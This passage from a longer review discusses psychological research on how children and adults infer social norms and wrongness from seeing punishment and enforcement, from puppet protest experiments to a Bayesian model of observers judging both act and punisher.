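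That comparison is clever because a taste for order can't explain the difference. But the effect is fairly small, and most infants let most of the puppet's moves pass. In the first experiment, infants intervened in 22 per cent of trials when an adult had presented the action as an established game, and in 8 per cent when the adult had seemed to make it up on the spot. Schmidt and colleagues accept that these infants may just have been helping the puppet to do what a knowledgeable adult had done. In their account, infants at this age expect a partner to do things as "we" have been doing them, which is something less than a social norm, and only later come to think of a standard that binds everybody in a group.

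These infants were the same age as those who had eavesdropped on an angry stranger. The eavesdropping infants stopped holding back once the stranger had turned away, but these infants corrected the puppet even after the adult had turned away. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but an 18-month-old may learn a rule more easily from a calm "must" than from an outburst, which leaves unclear what the angry person minds. Hardecker and Tomasello's two-year-olds may have kept quiet when they had seen no enforcement because they learned too little from a demonstration alone. Schmidt and colleagues similarly suggest that children under three may need more scaffolding or verbal instruction before they infer a norm.

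### When the adult punishes the wrong person

By the age of four, children do not simply repeat whatever punishment an adult shows them. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, Kenward and Östh (2012) used dolls to show 32 children stories in which one child attacked another without provocation and an adult then punished either the attacker or the victim. The experimenters asked the children to help retell the story and let them choose what the adult doll did.

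The demonstration influenced whom the children punished or told off, but only weakly if the adult doll had punished the victim. In that case, children tended to change the story and target the attacker. Kenward and Östh conclude that four-year-olds' tendency to pick out the wrongdoer is stronger than their tendency to copy adults, which other research has found to be very strong.

However, the children already knew that attacking people is wrong, so they could tell that the adult doll had the wrong target. A child who sees a teacher scold someone for putting a block on a sill has no such rule to judge by, and little choice but to trust the teacher. The experiment therefore shows that children can reject an enforcer's example when they know better, but not how they would respond to a mistaken scolding about something new.

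An experiment on entitlements in Brandl and colleagues' survey comes somewhat closer to that case. Three-year-olds watched someone play a game in the accepted way, or keep something they were entitled to have, while another character objected without justification. The children defended the person being criticized, with remarks like "Yes, you may play with it". They again knew the rules beforehand, though they had only just learned the rule of the game. If they had merely learned to join in whenever anybody told someone off, they would have sided with the objector.

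Children may also learn at home how readily to intervene. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* describes an experiment in which the transgressor was an adult, not a puppet, and even the youngest child, aged 41 months, hinted at disapproval. Parents' sensitivity to injustice was related to their children's early neural responses to violations, and these responses predicted whether the children gave something up to intervene. This correlation between parents and children doesn't show whether the children imitated their parents or resembled them for other reasons.

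### Inferring a rule from a single act

Three-year-olds often protest without having seen any enforcement, and several experiments have tried to find out how little evidence of a rule they need. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) describes an experiment with almost nothing to suggest a rule. An adult played a game without naming it or saying how it should be played. For half of the 64 children, the adult looked at the child and used the child's name. For the other half, the adult was a stranger who worked at a separate table and ignored everyone.

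The experimenters also varied how the adult approached the objects. Some children saw an adult who took out the objects as if they were familiar and used them right away. Others saw an adult who came across them in an unfamiliar box, muttered "Huh, what's that?" and seemed to make up an action. Both groups saw the same action. The puppet then said only "Now I have that" before doing something else with the objects, so its action did not conflict with its words.

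When the adult seemed to know what to do, 29 of 32 children protested in at least one of the four games, compared with 17 of 32 when the adult seemed to improvise. On average, children protested in 2.5 games in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no difference.

Children copied the confident adult more often, which could explain the extra protest if they simply objected to anyone who acted differently from them. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared only trials in which children had copied the whole action. Children still protested in 70 per cent of these trials if the adult had been confident and in 42 per cent if not. Some of the protest might also have been friendly advice, since a confident adult may look like someone who knows how the thing works best. But in the block game at least, the puppet's way worked just as well, because tipping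 the board also gets the block into the gutter.

About half of the children protested at least once even after an adult had visibly improvised. The researchers suggest that the puppet's blunders in the warm-up may have made the children more alert, or that children may start out assuming that whatever an adult does follows a rule. They call children who assume this "promiscuous normativists", by analogy with an older idea that young children are promiscuous teleologists, who see purposes in all kinds of things.

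In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's action even though the adult had done nothing in word or behaviour to indicate one. The children enforced the norm on others, so they did not treat the action merely as guidance for themselves. Schmidt and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper on infants that the children had only the adult's intentional action to go on. The 2016 paper describes this inference as a natural tendency to go from "is" to "ought".

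Children may draw a similar conclusion from what a group usually does. Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2017) reported that the presence of a group, a label for it and general statements about it all influence children to treat what the group does as what its members should do. This is a decent first guess for a small child, because what everyone in a household or a nursery does is very often what they are supposed to do. But the guess can be wrong, since the fact that most people go to the bakery on Saturdays is no reason to tell off someone who doesn't.

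Children hold some of these guesses more firmly than others. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, showed 48 three-year-olds an action with unfamiliar objects. Either an adult demonstrated it for the child, making eye contact and saying "Look!", or the child saw a stranger do it for herself at another table. Then five animal puppets in a row did it a different way, each adding to the evidence that people don't have to do it the adult's way. Children in both conditions protested in normative terms, but those who had been given a demonstration kept protesting for longer. Children who had been taught the action seem to have needed more contrary evidence before they gave up the rule.

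### What enforcement adds

Hardecker and Tomasello found that seeing a rule enforced increased protest among three-year-olds too. There are plausible reasons why it would, even if children that age assume a rule whenever an adult does something confidently and so may not seem to need enforcement.

Watching someone act shows a child one way to behave, but not which other ways are wrong. A child who sees an adult push a block with a bat can't tell whether pushing it by hand is also acceptable. If the adult objects when somebody tips the board, the child learns that tipping it is wrong. This fits the finding that enforcement increased children's protest against the act it targeted.

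Prohibitions are a harder case still. The girl in the nursery sees a boy deliberately put a block on the window sill, and nobody shows her the right way of keeping blocks off it. If she assumes rules as readily as these experiments suggest, she may conclude that the sill is where blocks go. (She may trust a boy less than an adult, and Schmidt and colleagues mention other children's actions as something still to test.) The teacher's "No!" would then have to reverse that conclusion. A child who assumes too many rules needs some way to discard the wrong ones, and other people's corrections are an obvious candidate.

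Enforcement might also make children hold on to a rule for longer, as teaching did in the experiment with five puppets. One could test this by having an adult correct the first puppet and counting how many later puppets the child corrects. Children may also learn from an adult's silence, since a child who sees an adult ignore one rule-breaking puppet after another might reasonably decide that nobody minds. Brandl and colleagues quote a similar suggestion from Rakoczy's own group, that a child might think an act must be within the rules because the adult does not object.

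Part of the effect, particularly in two-year-olds, is probably that seeing enforcement makes children more willing to speak up in general, because children who correct a clumsy puppet in the warm-up go on to protest more. But this can't be the whole explanation, since two-year-olds did not become more willing to object to the new act.

### Whom children correct

A child who accepts a rule needs some idea of whom it applies to. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, a member of the child's own group or another group broke either the rule of a simple game or a rule against harm. According to Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norm violations*, three-year-olds protested more about the game if the player belonged to their own group. They protested equally strongly about harm whichever group the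 person came from.

Copying alone does not easily explain this pattern. Nor can children simply have felt bolder, or more concerned, when dealing with their own group, because then they would have protested less when outsiders did harm. The natural reading is that three-year-olds see game rules as how "we" do things, and harm as wrong for anybody. They could instead care so much about harm that they object whoever does it, without any view about whom the rule covers. On either reading, they did not treat all forbidden acts alike.

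Group membership should affect learning as well as enforcement. If the girl sees a teacher from another nursery scold one of that nursery's children for putting a block on a sill, she might reasonably conclude that the rule applies only at that nursery. The 2012 experiment didn't test this, because it looked at whom children correct rather than whose corrections they learn from.

Most of this work uses puppets, and a child may enjoy correcting a puppet without being willing to correct a person. In *Children's norm enforcement in their interactions with peers*, Köymen, Lieven and colleagues (2014) put children in pairs and gave them things to sort. In some pairs, one child had instructions to sort by colour and the other by shape. Three-year-olds were less selective than older children about when they enforced norms on each other. They also tended to state the rule as a plain fact ("It works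 like this") rather than as an obligation ("You must do it like this"), as one would expect from children who assume rules too freely.

In Hardecker and colleagues' study, most children intervened both when they were the victims of a transgression and when it did not affect them. Children seem less likely to intervene as bystanders in everyday life. Hardecker and colleagues cite an observational study of kindergartens in which children told tales about broken conventions and, more often, about harm, but almost always when they were the victims themselves. The laboratory experiments show that small children can enforce rules as bystanders, at least with a puppet that has already acted foolishly, but they don't show that children often do so.

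### Are the rules of a game norms?

Many of these experiments teach children the rules of made-up games, and the philosopher Ingar Brinck objects that such rules are not social norms. Philosophers call the rules of chess constitutive because chess couldn't exist without them, whereas people could drive without traffic rules. Somebody who moves a rook diagonally isn't so much behaving badly as no longer playing chess. Likewise, Max may not be daxing when he tips the board, and a child who says "It does not go like this!" may be telling him what "daxing" means.

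According to Brandl and colleagues, Brinck argues that a constitutive rule has normative force only indirectly, through whoever sets the policy that people are to follow it. If so, a child could know how daxing is played without thinking that anyone ought to play it that way.

Brandl and colleagues also criticize the protest method, but they do not think this point alone undermines it. Constitutive rules regulate the activity they create, and chess players, for example, object to illegal moves. The children also seemed to do what Brinck asks for. They were ready to enforce the rules, and some physically stopped the puppet from tipping the board, which would be odd if they treated the rule as only a definition.

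Schmidt and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms*, explain that they study games to find out when children stop regarding rules as dictates from powerful authorities and begin to see them as something like agreements they have entered into. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, left groups of three five-year-olds to work on a task without adult guidance. The children made up their own norms about how to play and passed them on to newcomers in especially forceful and impersonal language.

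Children also protest outside games. In an experiment by Vaish and colleagues (2011), which Brandl and colleagues describe, a puppet tore up either another puppet's drawing or a blank sheet of paper. More three-year-olds protested when it tore up the drawing, though no one had taught them a rule about it.

So young children understand more than definitions, but they may not learn every kind of norm in the same way. Rakoczy and colleagues raise the possibility that games are special because, unlike property, they are separate from the rest of social life. The rule about the window sill does not create an activity, since children were putting blocks down all over the nursery before the teacher objected. A girl could learn games quickly and still be slow to learn a rule like this. The 2011 experiment is closer to her situation than the daxing game is, because nobody told the children in it that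 they were playing a game.

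## What children and adults conclude when told that an act is punished

In the protest experiments, the adult who enforced a rule had usually demonstrated the game too, so children could learn as much from the demonstration and the adult's manner as from the correction. Judgement studies leave out nearly all of these influences. The researcher describes an act, says whether people get punished for it, and asks how bad it is, so the participant has no enforcer to avoid and no behaviour to copy. But a participant who calls the act wrong may still mean only that it gets people into trouble, so the meaning of the answer depends heavily on exactly what the researcher asks.

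### Wrong, or just punished?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that children between about two and a half and six call acts wrong because they know that people are likely to be punished for them, and mean little more than that by "wrong". If he was right, a five-year-old who learns that an act is punished has learned that it is wrong in her sense of the word, and there is no point in asking whether she expects a penalty or accepts a rule.

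Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel tried to show that this was mistaken, using interviews that included the question about authority described earlier. He and his collaborators also asked whether the act would be wrong at another school, and why. Most children said that hitting, stealing and destroying other people's property would be wrong anywhere, whatever the principal said, usually because of the harm. They thought chewing gum in class was wrong only where a rule forbade it, and gave reasons such as what people expect, what the teacher says and the threat of punishment. Most children answered differently about the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday.

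So preschoolers do not treat "wrong" and "punished" as synonyms, at least for familiar acts. When they do mention punishment, it is mostly to explain why people should follow conventions. They might still rely on other people's responses to judge an unfamiliar act. Turiel thought the most important response was the victim's. Nucci and Turiel (1976) rated 98 transgressions they had observed in four preschools, and concluded that the victim's response gives even very young children the essential information that an act is unjust.

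In 1985, the psychologist Judith Smetana told preschoolers about invented acts and described how other people responded to them, so the children could not rely on what they already knew about hitting or stealing. Rottman et al. (2017) cite this work as evidence that children can use signs of distress as a cue that an act is morally wrong, but add that children sometimes show moral concern without such a cue.

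If victims' distress marks an act as morally wrong, a scolding alone should teach less than a scolding for an act that upsets someone. Nobody cries when the boy in the nursery puts a block on the window sill. The girl hears only the teacher's "No! Not there!", so she can sensibly conclude that this nursery has a rule about the sill, which the teacher could change. If the teacher scolded him for an unfamiliar act that made another child cry, the girl would have reason to think the act wrong at any nursery.

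### A world where thieves go free

Bregant, Shaw and Kinzler (2016), in *Intuitive Jurisprudence*, asked 80 children aged five to eight about stealing in a world where thieves are never punished. Most said that stealing there was not "bad".

This is hard to reconcile with Turiel's results, since stealing was one of his clear cases of an act that children call wrong whether or not there is a rule against it. Perhaps the children took "bad" to mean "the sort of thing you get into trouble for", as Kohlberg would have expected. But some of them were eight, well past the age at which even Kohlberg thought children reason like this. They may instead have treated the missing punishment as information about the imaginary world. If nobody there ever punishes a thief, perhaps people there don't mind having their things taken. Children who reasoned like this were inferring from the lack of sanctions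 that there was no norm.

I think the information reading is more plausible, because so many interviews support Turiel, but a single question about badness can't settle it. It would help to ask the same children whether the victims in that world are upset, and whether it would be all right for the child to steal there.

Children also liked the victim of a theft more if the thief was punished than if the thief got away with it. In Kenworthey Bilz's experiments on various crimes, punishment likewise raised the victim's social standing and lowered the offender's. Observers can therefore learn from punishment both which acts are wrong and whose interests count. If a teacher scolds children for hitting Anna but never for hitting Tom, the rest of the class may conclude that Tom matters less.

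Bregant and colleagues also found that children expected a punished thief to be less likely to steal again, but found no evidence that they expected punishment to deter anyone else. The study had little room to detect such an expectation, because the children were reluctant to say that a character who wasn't a thief would steal, whether or not thieves were punished. It would be odd if they didn't expect punishment to deter others, because children that age do hold back after seeing other people punished.

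### What punishment suggests about how common an act is

In a doctoral dissertation, *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, Bregant (2018) followed this up with simpler questions at a science museum. In the first study, 77 children aged four to eleven heard about Square World and Triangle World. Those who do bad things are always punished in one world and never punished in the other. Bregant asked the children in which world more bad things happen and in which they would rather live.

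Of the four- and five-year-olds, 46 per cent thought that more bad things happen in the world without punishment, compared with 78 per cent of the ten- and eleven-year-olds. The age groups differed even more in their preferences, with 96 per cent of the youngest children wanting to live in the world without punishment but only 22 per cent of the oldest. In the 2016 study, children who chose the world without punishment tended to say that they wouldn't get punished there, whereas those who chose the world with punishment tended to imagine themselves as victims.

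The young children might have counted punishment itself among the "bad things". To rule this out, Bregant told another 86 children, aged three to eleven, that triangles are always punished for punching other triangles but never for kicking them, or the reverse, and asked which act happens more often. The pattern was much the same. Among three- to five-year-olds, 45 per cent said the unpunished act was more common, about what guessing would produce, compared with 84 per cent of ten- and eleven-year-olds.

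Older children expect punishment to make an act rarer. Younger children could be guessing, or some could be reasoning in the other direction, that if punching always gets punished, people must punch a lot. That inference can be reasonable, since a sign saying "Do not feed the ducks" suggests that people have been feeding them. A sanction is therefore poor evidence of a descriptive norm, because the same scolding can suggest that an act is common or that it is rare.

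### Blicking and gomping

Adults already have views about stealing and punching, so Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment*, asked them about made-up acts. They recruited 270 adults through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and told them to imagine a planet of aliens who do two things that people on Earth don't, "blicking" and "gomping".

Some participants read that aliens are generally punished for one act and not for the other. Others read that one act generally makes an alien disliked and the other doesn't. A third group read that one act leads to punishment but not dislike, and the other to dislike but not punishment. Participants then chose which act was morally worse and which was more harmful, with "about the same" as an option, and rated each act separately.

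In a second study, 125 people answered a question about which act was more disgusting instead of the question about wrongness. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Information about the two acts | Question | First act | Second act | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: punished / not punished | Morally worse | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Study 1: punished / not punished | More harmful | 92 | 2 | 6 |
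| Study 1: disliked / not disliked | Morally worse | 83 | 2 | 15 |
| Study 1: disliked / not disliked | More harmful | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Study 1: punished only / disliked only | Morally worse | 42 | 43 | 15 |
| Study 1: punished only / disliked only | More harmful | 65 | 19 | 17 |
| Study 2: punished / not punished | More harmful | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Study 2: punished / not punished | More disgusting | 74 | 9 | 16 |
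| Study 2: disliked / not disliked | More harmful | 73 | 12 | 15 |
| Study 2: disliked / not disliked | More disgusting | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| Study 2: punished only / disliked only | More harmful | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Study 2: punished only / disliked only | More disgusting | 15 | 63 | 22 |

The 93 per cent corrects the manuscript, which gives 73 per cent, or 30 people. The group had 43 members and only three gave other answers, which leaves 40, and the reported test statistic also fits 40. The figure of 30 belongs to the "disliked" group and was probably copied by accident. Bregant's dissertation has the same error. The abstract of the published *Crime Because Punishment* gives 890 participants across the four experiments, but the samples in the manuscript add up to 960. The published analyses may therefore rest on slightly different groups of people, and the exact percentages are less certain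 than the overall pattern.

The adults were willing to condemn an act about which they knew nothing except that aliens get punished for it. But they were nearly as willing to condemn an act that merely makes aliens disliked, and when the two kinds of information conflicted, they split evenly on which act was worse. On this evidence, punishment has no special power to make an act look immoral. (When Bregant and colleagues repeated the conflicting condition, people leaned slightly towards the punished act, but the difference fell short of statistical significance.)

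Punishment did stand out as a sign of harm, but most people picked the disliked act as the more disgusting one. This suggests that punishment isn't just a stronger form of dislike, since the punished act would then have seemed worse in every respect. Bregant and colleagues suggest that people keep their distance from those they dislike, much as they do from things that disgust them, but usually decide how harshly to punish by looking at the harm. They think that the two effects might cancel out when people judge wrongness overall. That is possible, but the second study didn't test it because nobody in it judged wrongness.

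People may come to link punishment with harm because the two often occur together. Bregant and colleagues similarly suggest that people are so used to fitting punishments to harms that they automatically infer harm from punishment. General-purpose learning of the kind Heyes describes would be enough to produce this link. Alternatively, participants may have reasoned that aliens wouldn't bother to punish an act unless it hurt somebody. Participants would give the same answers in either case.

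### Firewood and switchblades

Bregant and colleagues then tested 38 real acts and picked two that people had rated as neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless: bringing firewood from another part of the country into a state park, and betting on professional sport outside a licensed casino. They told 161 adults that both were illegal in most places but that enforcement varied. Each participant read that one act was punished in most places and the other was not.

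On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the firewood act as more harmful if they believed it was punished (45 vs. 29). For gambling, the difference was small and not statistically significant (31 vs. 28). In a larger study of 404 people, with an analysis plan registered in advance, Bregant and colleagues tested the firewood act again along with three new acts, and asked about wrongness as well as harm.

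| Act | Harm, if punished | Harm, if not | Wrongness, if punished | Wrongness, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking home something an employer is throwing away | 23.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| Carrying a switchblade knife | 46.6 | 34.9 | 40.7 | 29.2 |
| Taking a shortcut past "no trespassing" signs | 32.7 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Bringing firewood into a state park | 42.1 | 32.0 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
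| All four acts | 36.2 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 33.4 |

The differences for firewood and the switchblade were statistically significant on both scales. The others were not, although the harm rating for trespassing came close.

The average difference for real acts, about seven points, is far smaller than the differences between alien acts, as one would expect if people already had opinions about most of them. Most people understand what cutting across somebody's land involves, so being told how often the police act on it adds little. Far fewer know that a park might ban firewood because it can carry insects that kill trees, so someone who learns that people are punished for bringing it in may reasonably suspect that there is a good reason.

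For real acts, punishment affected judgments of wrongness about as much as judgments of harm (6.9 points against 7.0), making the acts seem somewhat worse in both respects. The evidence for a special link between punishment and harm therefore comes from the experiments in which people chose between a punished alien act and a disliked one.

### How much the method can show

In the alien planet study, participants had one fact about each act and a question that more or less required them to use it. They could answer "about the same", but few did. Somebody who reads that blicking is punished and gomping isn't, and is then asked which is morally worse, can easily guess which answer the researcher has in mind. So the 90 per cent doesn't measure how often people would draw this conclusion without being asked.

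The conflicting conditions are much harder to explain this way. Participants had two facts pointing in opposite directions, and nothing in the question told them which to prefer, yet they still picked the punished act for harm and the disliked act for disgust. They may have been going by which words usually go together, but they weren't just giving the only answer available.

The wording may have encouraged people to think of harm, though. Participants in the conflicting conditions read about an alien who "blicks another alien", which suggests that blicking is done to somebody else. If the aliens had blicked alone, people might have inferred harm less readily.

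The four studies also lacked a comparison group that rated the acts without being told how others respond to them. The difference between the punished and unpunished versions could therefore arise because punishment makes an act look worse or because a lack of punishment makes it look better. Lack of punishment probably matters a good deal in the studies of real acts, where participants read that an act was illegal but that most places don't punish it, which sounds like an official admission that the act is harmless. The finding that some children said stealing was fine in a world without punishment also suggests that people draw conclusions from its absence.

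Bregant and colleagues worry that when large companies settle with the authorities without admitting wrongdoing, the public might conclude that the misconduct did little harm. But people usually have some idea why an offender escaped punishment, and Bregant and colleagues point out that people may draw very different conclusions if the act was legal, if nobody reported it, or if nobody could prove it. Participants in their study had no such explanation.

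Participants may also have been applying standards other than their own. A visitor to the alien planet could report that blicking is wrong there, as an anthropologist reports a taboo, without thinking it wrong herself. Such an answer shows that the participant has inferred a norm, not that she accepts it. The harm judgements are better evidence of what participants themselves believed, because whether an act hurts someone isn't a matter of local opinion. So are the ratings of real acts, which participants presumably judged by their own standards, though those ratings changed only a little.

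Finally, people who see a scolding have to work out whether the teacher is angry about the block, the sill or the boy, and whether other teachers would mind. The researcher has already done this for participants who are told that an act is "generally punished". In *Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes*, Ganzetti, McEllin and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to real life in this respect. They showed adults photographs of someone doing something familiar, like peeling potatoes, or something baffling, like putting a stick in a balloon. Participants then saw another person's angry or neutral face, and chose the face they expected from a new person who saw the same act. This tests whether people generalise from one reaction to strangers, which researchers assumed in the alien studies. But it measures only what reaction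 people expect, and someone can expect anger without thinking it deserved.

### What children think of people who enforce rules

Observers are more likely to accept a rule if they approve of the person enforcing it, and by about the age of five, children generally approve of enforcers. When researchers described one bystander who responded to a transgression and another who did nothing, five-year-olds judged the enforcer more favourably, preferred her, and gave her more resources. Four-year-olds did not show this preference. Children of around five also prefer people who protest or tell an adult to people who do nothing, and they think it is right and fair to send a wrongdoer to "time-out".

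Four-year-olds don't favour enforcers, which is a little surprising given that three-year-olds readily tell off a puppet for playing a game wrongly. Children seem to object to mistakes before they admire others who object. Perhaps younger children think about the game or the victim, and only later consider what sort of person steps in and what sort looks away.

Children also seem to hold some people more responsible than others for stepping in. From about age four, they say that bystanders ought to get a wrongdoer into trouble, particularly bystanders in authority. This fits the earlier finding that 17-month-olds looked longer when a leader, but not an equal, ignored an unfair division of toys. It also means that a child who sees a teacher scold somebody can take the scolding as part of the teacher's role.

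Children rate punishers well, but like adults, they rate people who compensate the victim even better. Seeing a bystander replace a stolen toy also gives an observer evidence about the theft, since people usually compensate only those who have lost something. If the victim's distress is an important cue for young children, seeing a teacher comfort the victim might teach them as much as seeing her scold the thief. Researchers could easily test this with invented acts.

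In all of these studies, the children could tell that the transgressor had done something wrong, so the ratings may not apply to someone who punishes an unfamiliar act.

### Severe penalties for a familiar act

If people infer from punishment that an act is wrong, they should infer from harsher punishment that it is very wrong. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) reports partial support for this. In research by Laetitia Mulder, a larger fine for cheating led people to disapprove of it more, both in a money game and in a hypothetical scenario.

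Ben Depoorter and Sven Vanneste studied online music sharing, an act on which people were divided. In the early 2000s, many young adults were sharing music files in breach of copyright. Learning of more severe proposed sanctions led people who had never shared files to judge file-sharing more unethical, but led those who had shared files to judge it less unethical.

People who had never shared files behaved much like the participants on the alien planet, who had few fixed ideas and took punishment as evidence. Those who had shared files had plenty of other evidence, since they knew what file-sharing involved, probably had friends who did it, and had presumably not seen anyone hurt by it. A heavy penalty for something they considered harmless could seem absurd to them without making the act seem worse.

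That explains why they might ignore the sanctions, but not why harsher ones made them more lenient towards file-sharing. Perhaps they felt accused and looked for reasons to think they had done nothing wrong. Or perhaps the harshness made them suspicious of whoever was behind the sanctions, as other adults sometimes suspect severe punishers of selfish motives. On that view, a severe sanction makes people think worse of either the act or the punisher, whichever they were less sure about beforehand.

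The two groups were self-selected, so they may have differed in other ways, such as in how much they already respected the law. But fear of a penalty would not easily explain the file-sharers' response. They had the most to fear from harsh sanctions, yet such sanctions made them less inclined to think they had done something wrong.

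## Models of how observers judge the act and the punisher together

The file-sharers and the people who had never shared files drew opposite conclusions from the same harsh sanctions. Radkani and Saxe think that neither group necessarily reasoned badly. People who see a punishment can learn about both the act and the punisher, and how much they learn about one depends on what they already believe about the other. If a teacher punishes a child for putting blocks on a window sill, a girl who trusts the teacher and has never thought about the act will learn about the act, while a girl who is sure that it does no harm will learn about the teacher.

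Radkani and Saxe tested this idea in a small study in 2023. In August 2025, they and Joshua Tenenbaum published a mathematical model of what observers infer, three larger experiments to test it, and a fourth on how groups diverge. The model is Bayesian, so it calculates how far a piece of evidence should change an existing belief.

### Bayes' rule

Davis, Allen and colleagues give a simple case in *Inference from social evaluation*. Andrew does a group project with Amanda and George, the group gets a failing grade, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. A listener tries to infer which of them didn't try very hard. Suppose the listener initially thinks George and Amanda are equally likely to have slacked, and that Andrew would blame George with probability 0.8 if George slacked and 0.3 if Amanda did.

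The listener multiplies the starting probability of each story by the chance that Andrew would blame George if that story were true. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the story in which George slacked and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the other. The total is 0.55, and the first story's share of it is 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73 per cent. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in general form:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

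H is the hypothesis that George slacked, and E is the evidence that Andrew blamed him. P(H | E) is the probability that George slacked given that Andrew blamed him, and P(E) is the total probability that Andrew would blame him, here 0.55.

Andrew's blame is informative only because he is more likely to blame George if George deserves it. If he blamed George whatever happened, the listener's estimate that George deserves blame would stay at 50 per cent. Similarly, an observer learns nothing about any rule on window sills from a teacher who scolds the same boy all day, whatever he does.

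People do seem able to work backwards from blame or praise to the details of an act. Davis and colleagues gave 50 adults 15 short stories in which somebody blamed one person more than another, and asked them to infer, for example, who had tried less, known more or acted on purpose. On average they gave the predicted answer in 13 of the 15 stories. In another experiment, people saw how much praise someone got for fetching a colleague's coffee and inferred which of two routes the person had walked. Their inferences were systematic, though somewhat cruder than their own judgements about who deserved praise. Their own praise depended mainly on how far the person had gone out of the way, but when they inferred the route from praise, they gave more weight to the total length of the walk, perhaps because it was easier to compare.

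The listener in these stories uses a known rule (people should pull their weight) to work out the facts, whereas an observer of a scolding usually has to work out the rule from facts she already knows. The calculation is the same, but she may also be unsure how to judge the enforcer, in which case she has to work out both at once.

### One punishment, two observers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two observers see somebody punish an unfamiliar act. Both think beforehand that the act is as likely to be wrong as harmless. Both believe that a fair punisher would punish a wrong act with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1, while a biased punisher would punish a wrong act with probability 0.7 and a harmless one with probability 0.6. They differ only in that the first is 90 per cent sure that the punisher is fair and the second is 20 per cent sure.

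There are four possible situations. Each observer multiplies the probability of each situation by the chance of a punishment in that situation.

| Punisher and act | Chance of punishment | First observer, beforehand | First observer, product | Second observer, beforehand | Second observer, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, wrong | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.360 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fair, harmless | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
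| Biased, wrong | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Biased, harmless | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.470 | 1 | 0.61 |

Each observer's new confidence that the act is wrong is the sum of the two products in which it is wrong, divided by the total. This is (0.360 + 0.035) ÷ 0.470 = 84 per cent for the first observer and (0.08 + 0.28) ÷ 0.61 = 59 per cent for the second. Each observer's new trust in the punisher is the sum of the two products in which the punisher is fair, divided by the same total. This is (0.360 + 0.045) ÷ 0.470 = 86 per cent for the first observer and (0.08 + 0.01) ÷ 0.61 = 15 per cent for the second.

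A single punishment raises the trusting observer's belief that the act was wrong from 50 to 84 per cent, but the distrustful observer's only from 50 to 59. The trusting observer thinks the punishment was about five times as likely if the act was wrong as if it was harmless. The distrustful observer thinks it was only about 1.4 times as likely, because she expects this punisher to punish nearly everything. Both also trust the punisher a little less, because biased people punish more often and neither observer could be sure that the act deserved punishment.

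The two observers nevertheless make similar predictions. If somebody does the same thing in front of the same punisher, the first observer should expect another punishment with a probability of 71 per cent, and the second 66 per cent. So they would probably behave much alike in the punisher's presence, although one has mostly learned a rule and the other has mostly learned to expect a penalty.

Observers also learn when the punisher does nothing. If the punisher had let the act pass, the first observer would be only 20 per cent sure that it was wrong, and the second 36 per cent sure.

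### What the model assumes about punishers

The example has only two kinds of punisher and two kinds of act. In the 2025 model, the act can be wrong to any degree, and the punisher can have three motives of varying strength. Observers imagine an authority who chooses between doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly, and who weighs three consequences of each option.

The first consequence is the harm to the target. An impartial authority gives it little weight in either direction, whereas one who dislikes the target counts the harm as a gain, and one who likes the target counts it as a loss. The second is the cost or benefit to the authority, which matters more to a selfish authority. The third is proportionality. An authority who cares about justice wants the harm of the punishment to fit the wrongness of the act, and dislikes responses that are too lenient or too harsh. Leaving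 out two constants that set the scale, the authority's total for an option p is:

U(p) = bias × harm(p) + justice × proportionality(p) + selfishness × own gain or loss(p)

Harm is always a negative number, so a negative bias makes harsh options more attractive. The authority usually picks the option with the highest total, but sometimes picks another, as real people do. The observer then uses Bayes' rule and her prior beliefs to work out which combination of wrongness, bias, justice and selfishness most probably produced the punishment.

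In the model, an act's wrongness affects the punishment only through the authority's concern for proportionality. An observer who thinks the authority does not care about justice at all should therefore learn nothing about the act from the punishment. How much an observer learns also depends on how sure she already is. If two people both suspect that an act is slightly wrong, the one who is less sure should change her mind more.

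The model thus splits legitimacy into three beliefs, about bias, justice and selfishness, that a punishment can change separately.

### Imaginary villages

The researchers controlled participants' prior beliefs by setting the stories in made-up societies. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was and how just, biased and selfish Paji was. They then rated all four again for each of Paji's three possible responses. They could also answer that they didn't know and that all values were equally likely.

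Radkani and Saxe ran the first version in 2023 with 100 American adults and five such stories. The three experiments in the 2025 paper had 1,254 participants, again English-speaking adults in the United States recruited online. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses in advance. In the first experiment, with 358 people, some stories described the act as harmful and rare, harmless and common, or something in between. Others described only the authority, as someone who cared about justice or did not particularly care, and some gave no hints. The second, with 535 people, also made the authority an ally or a competitor of the target. In the third, with 361 people, punishing harmed the authority, benefited them, or did neither.

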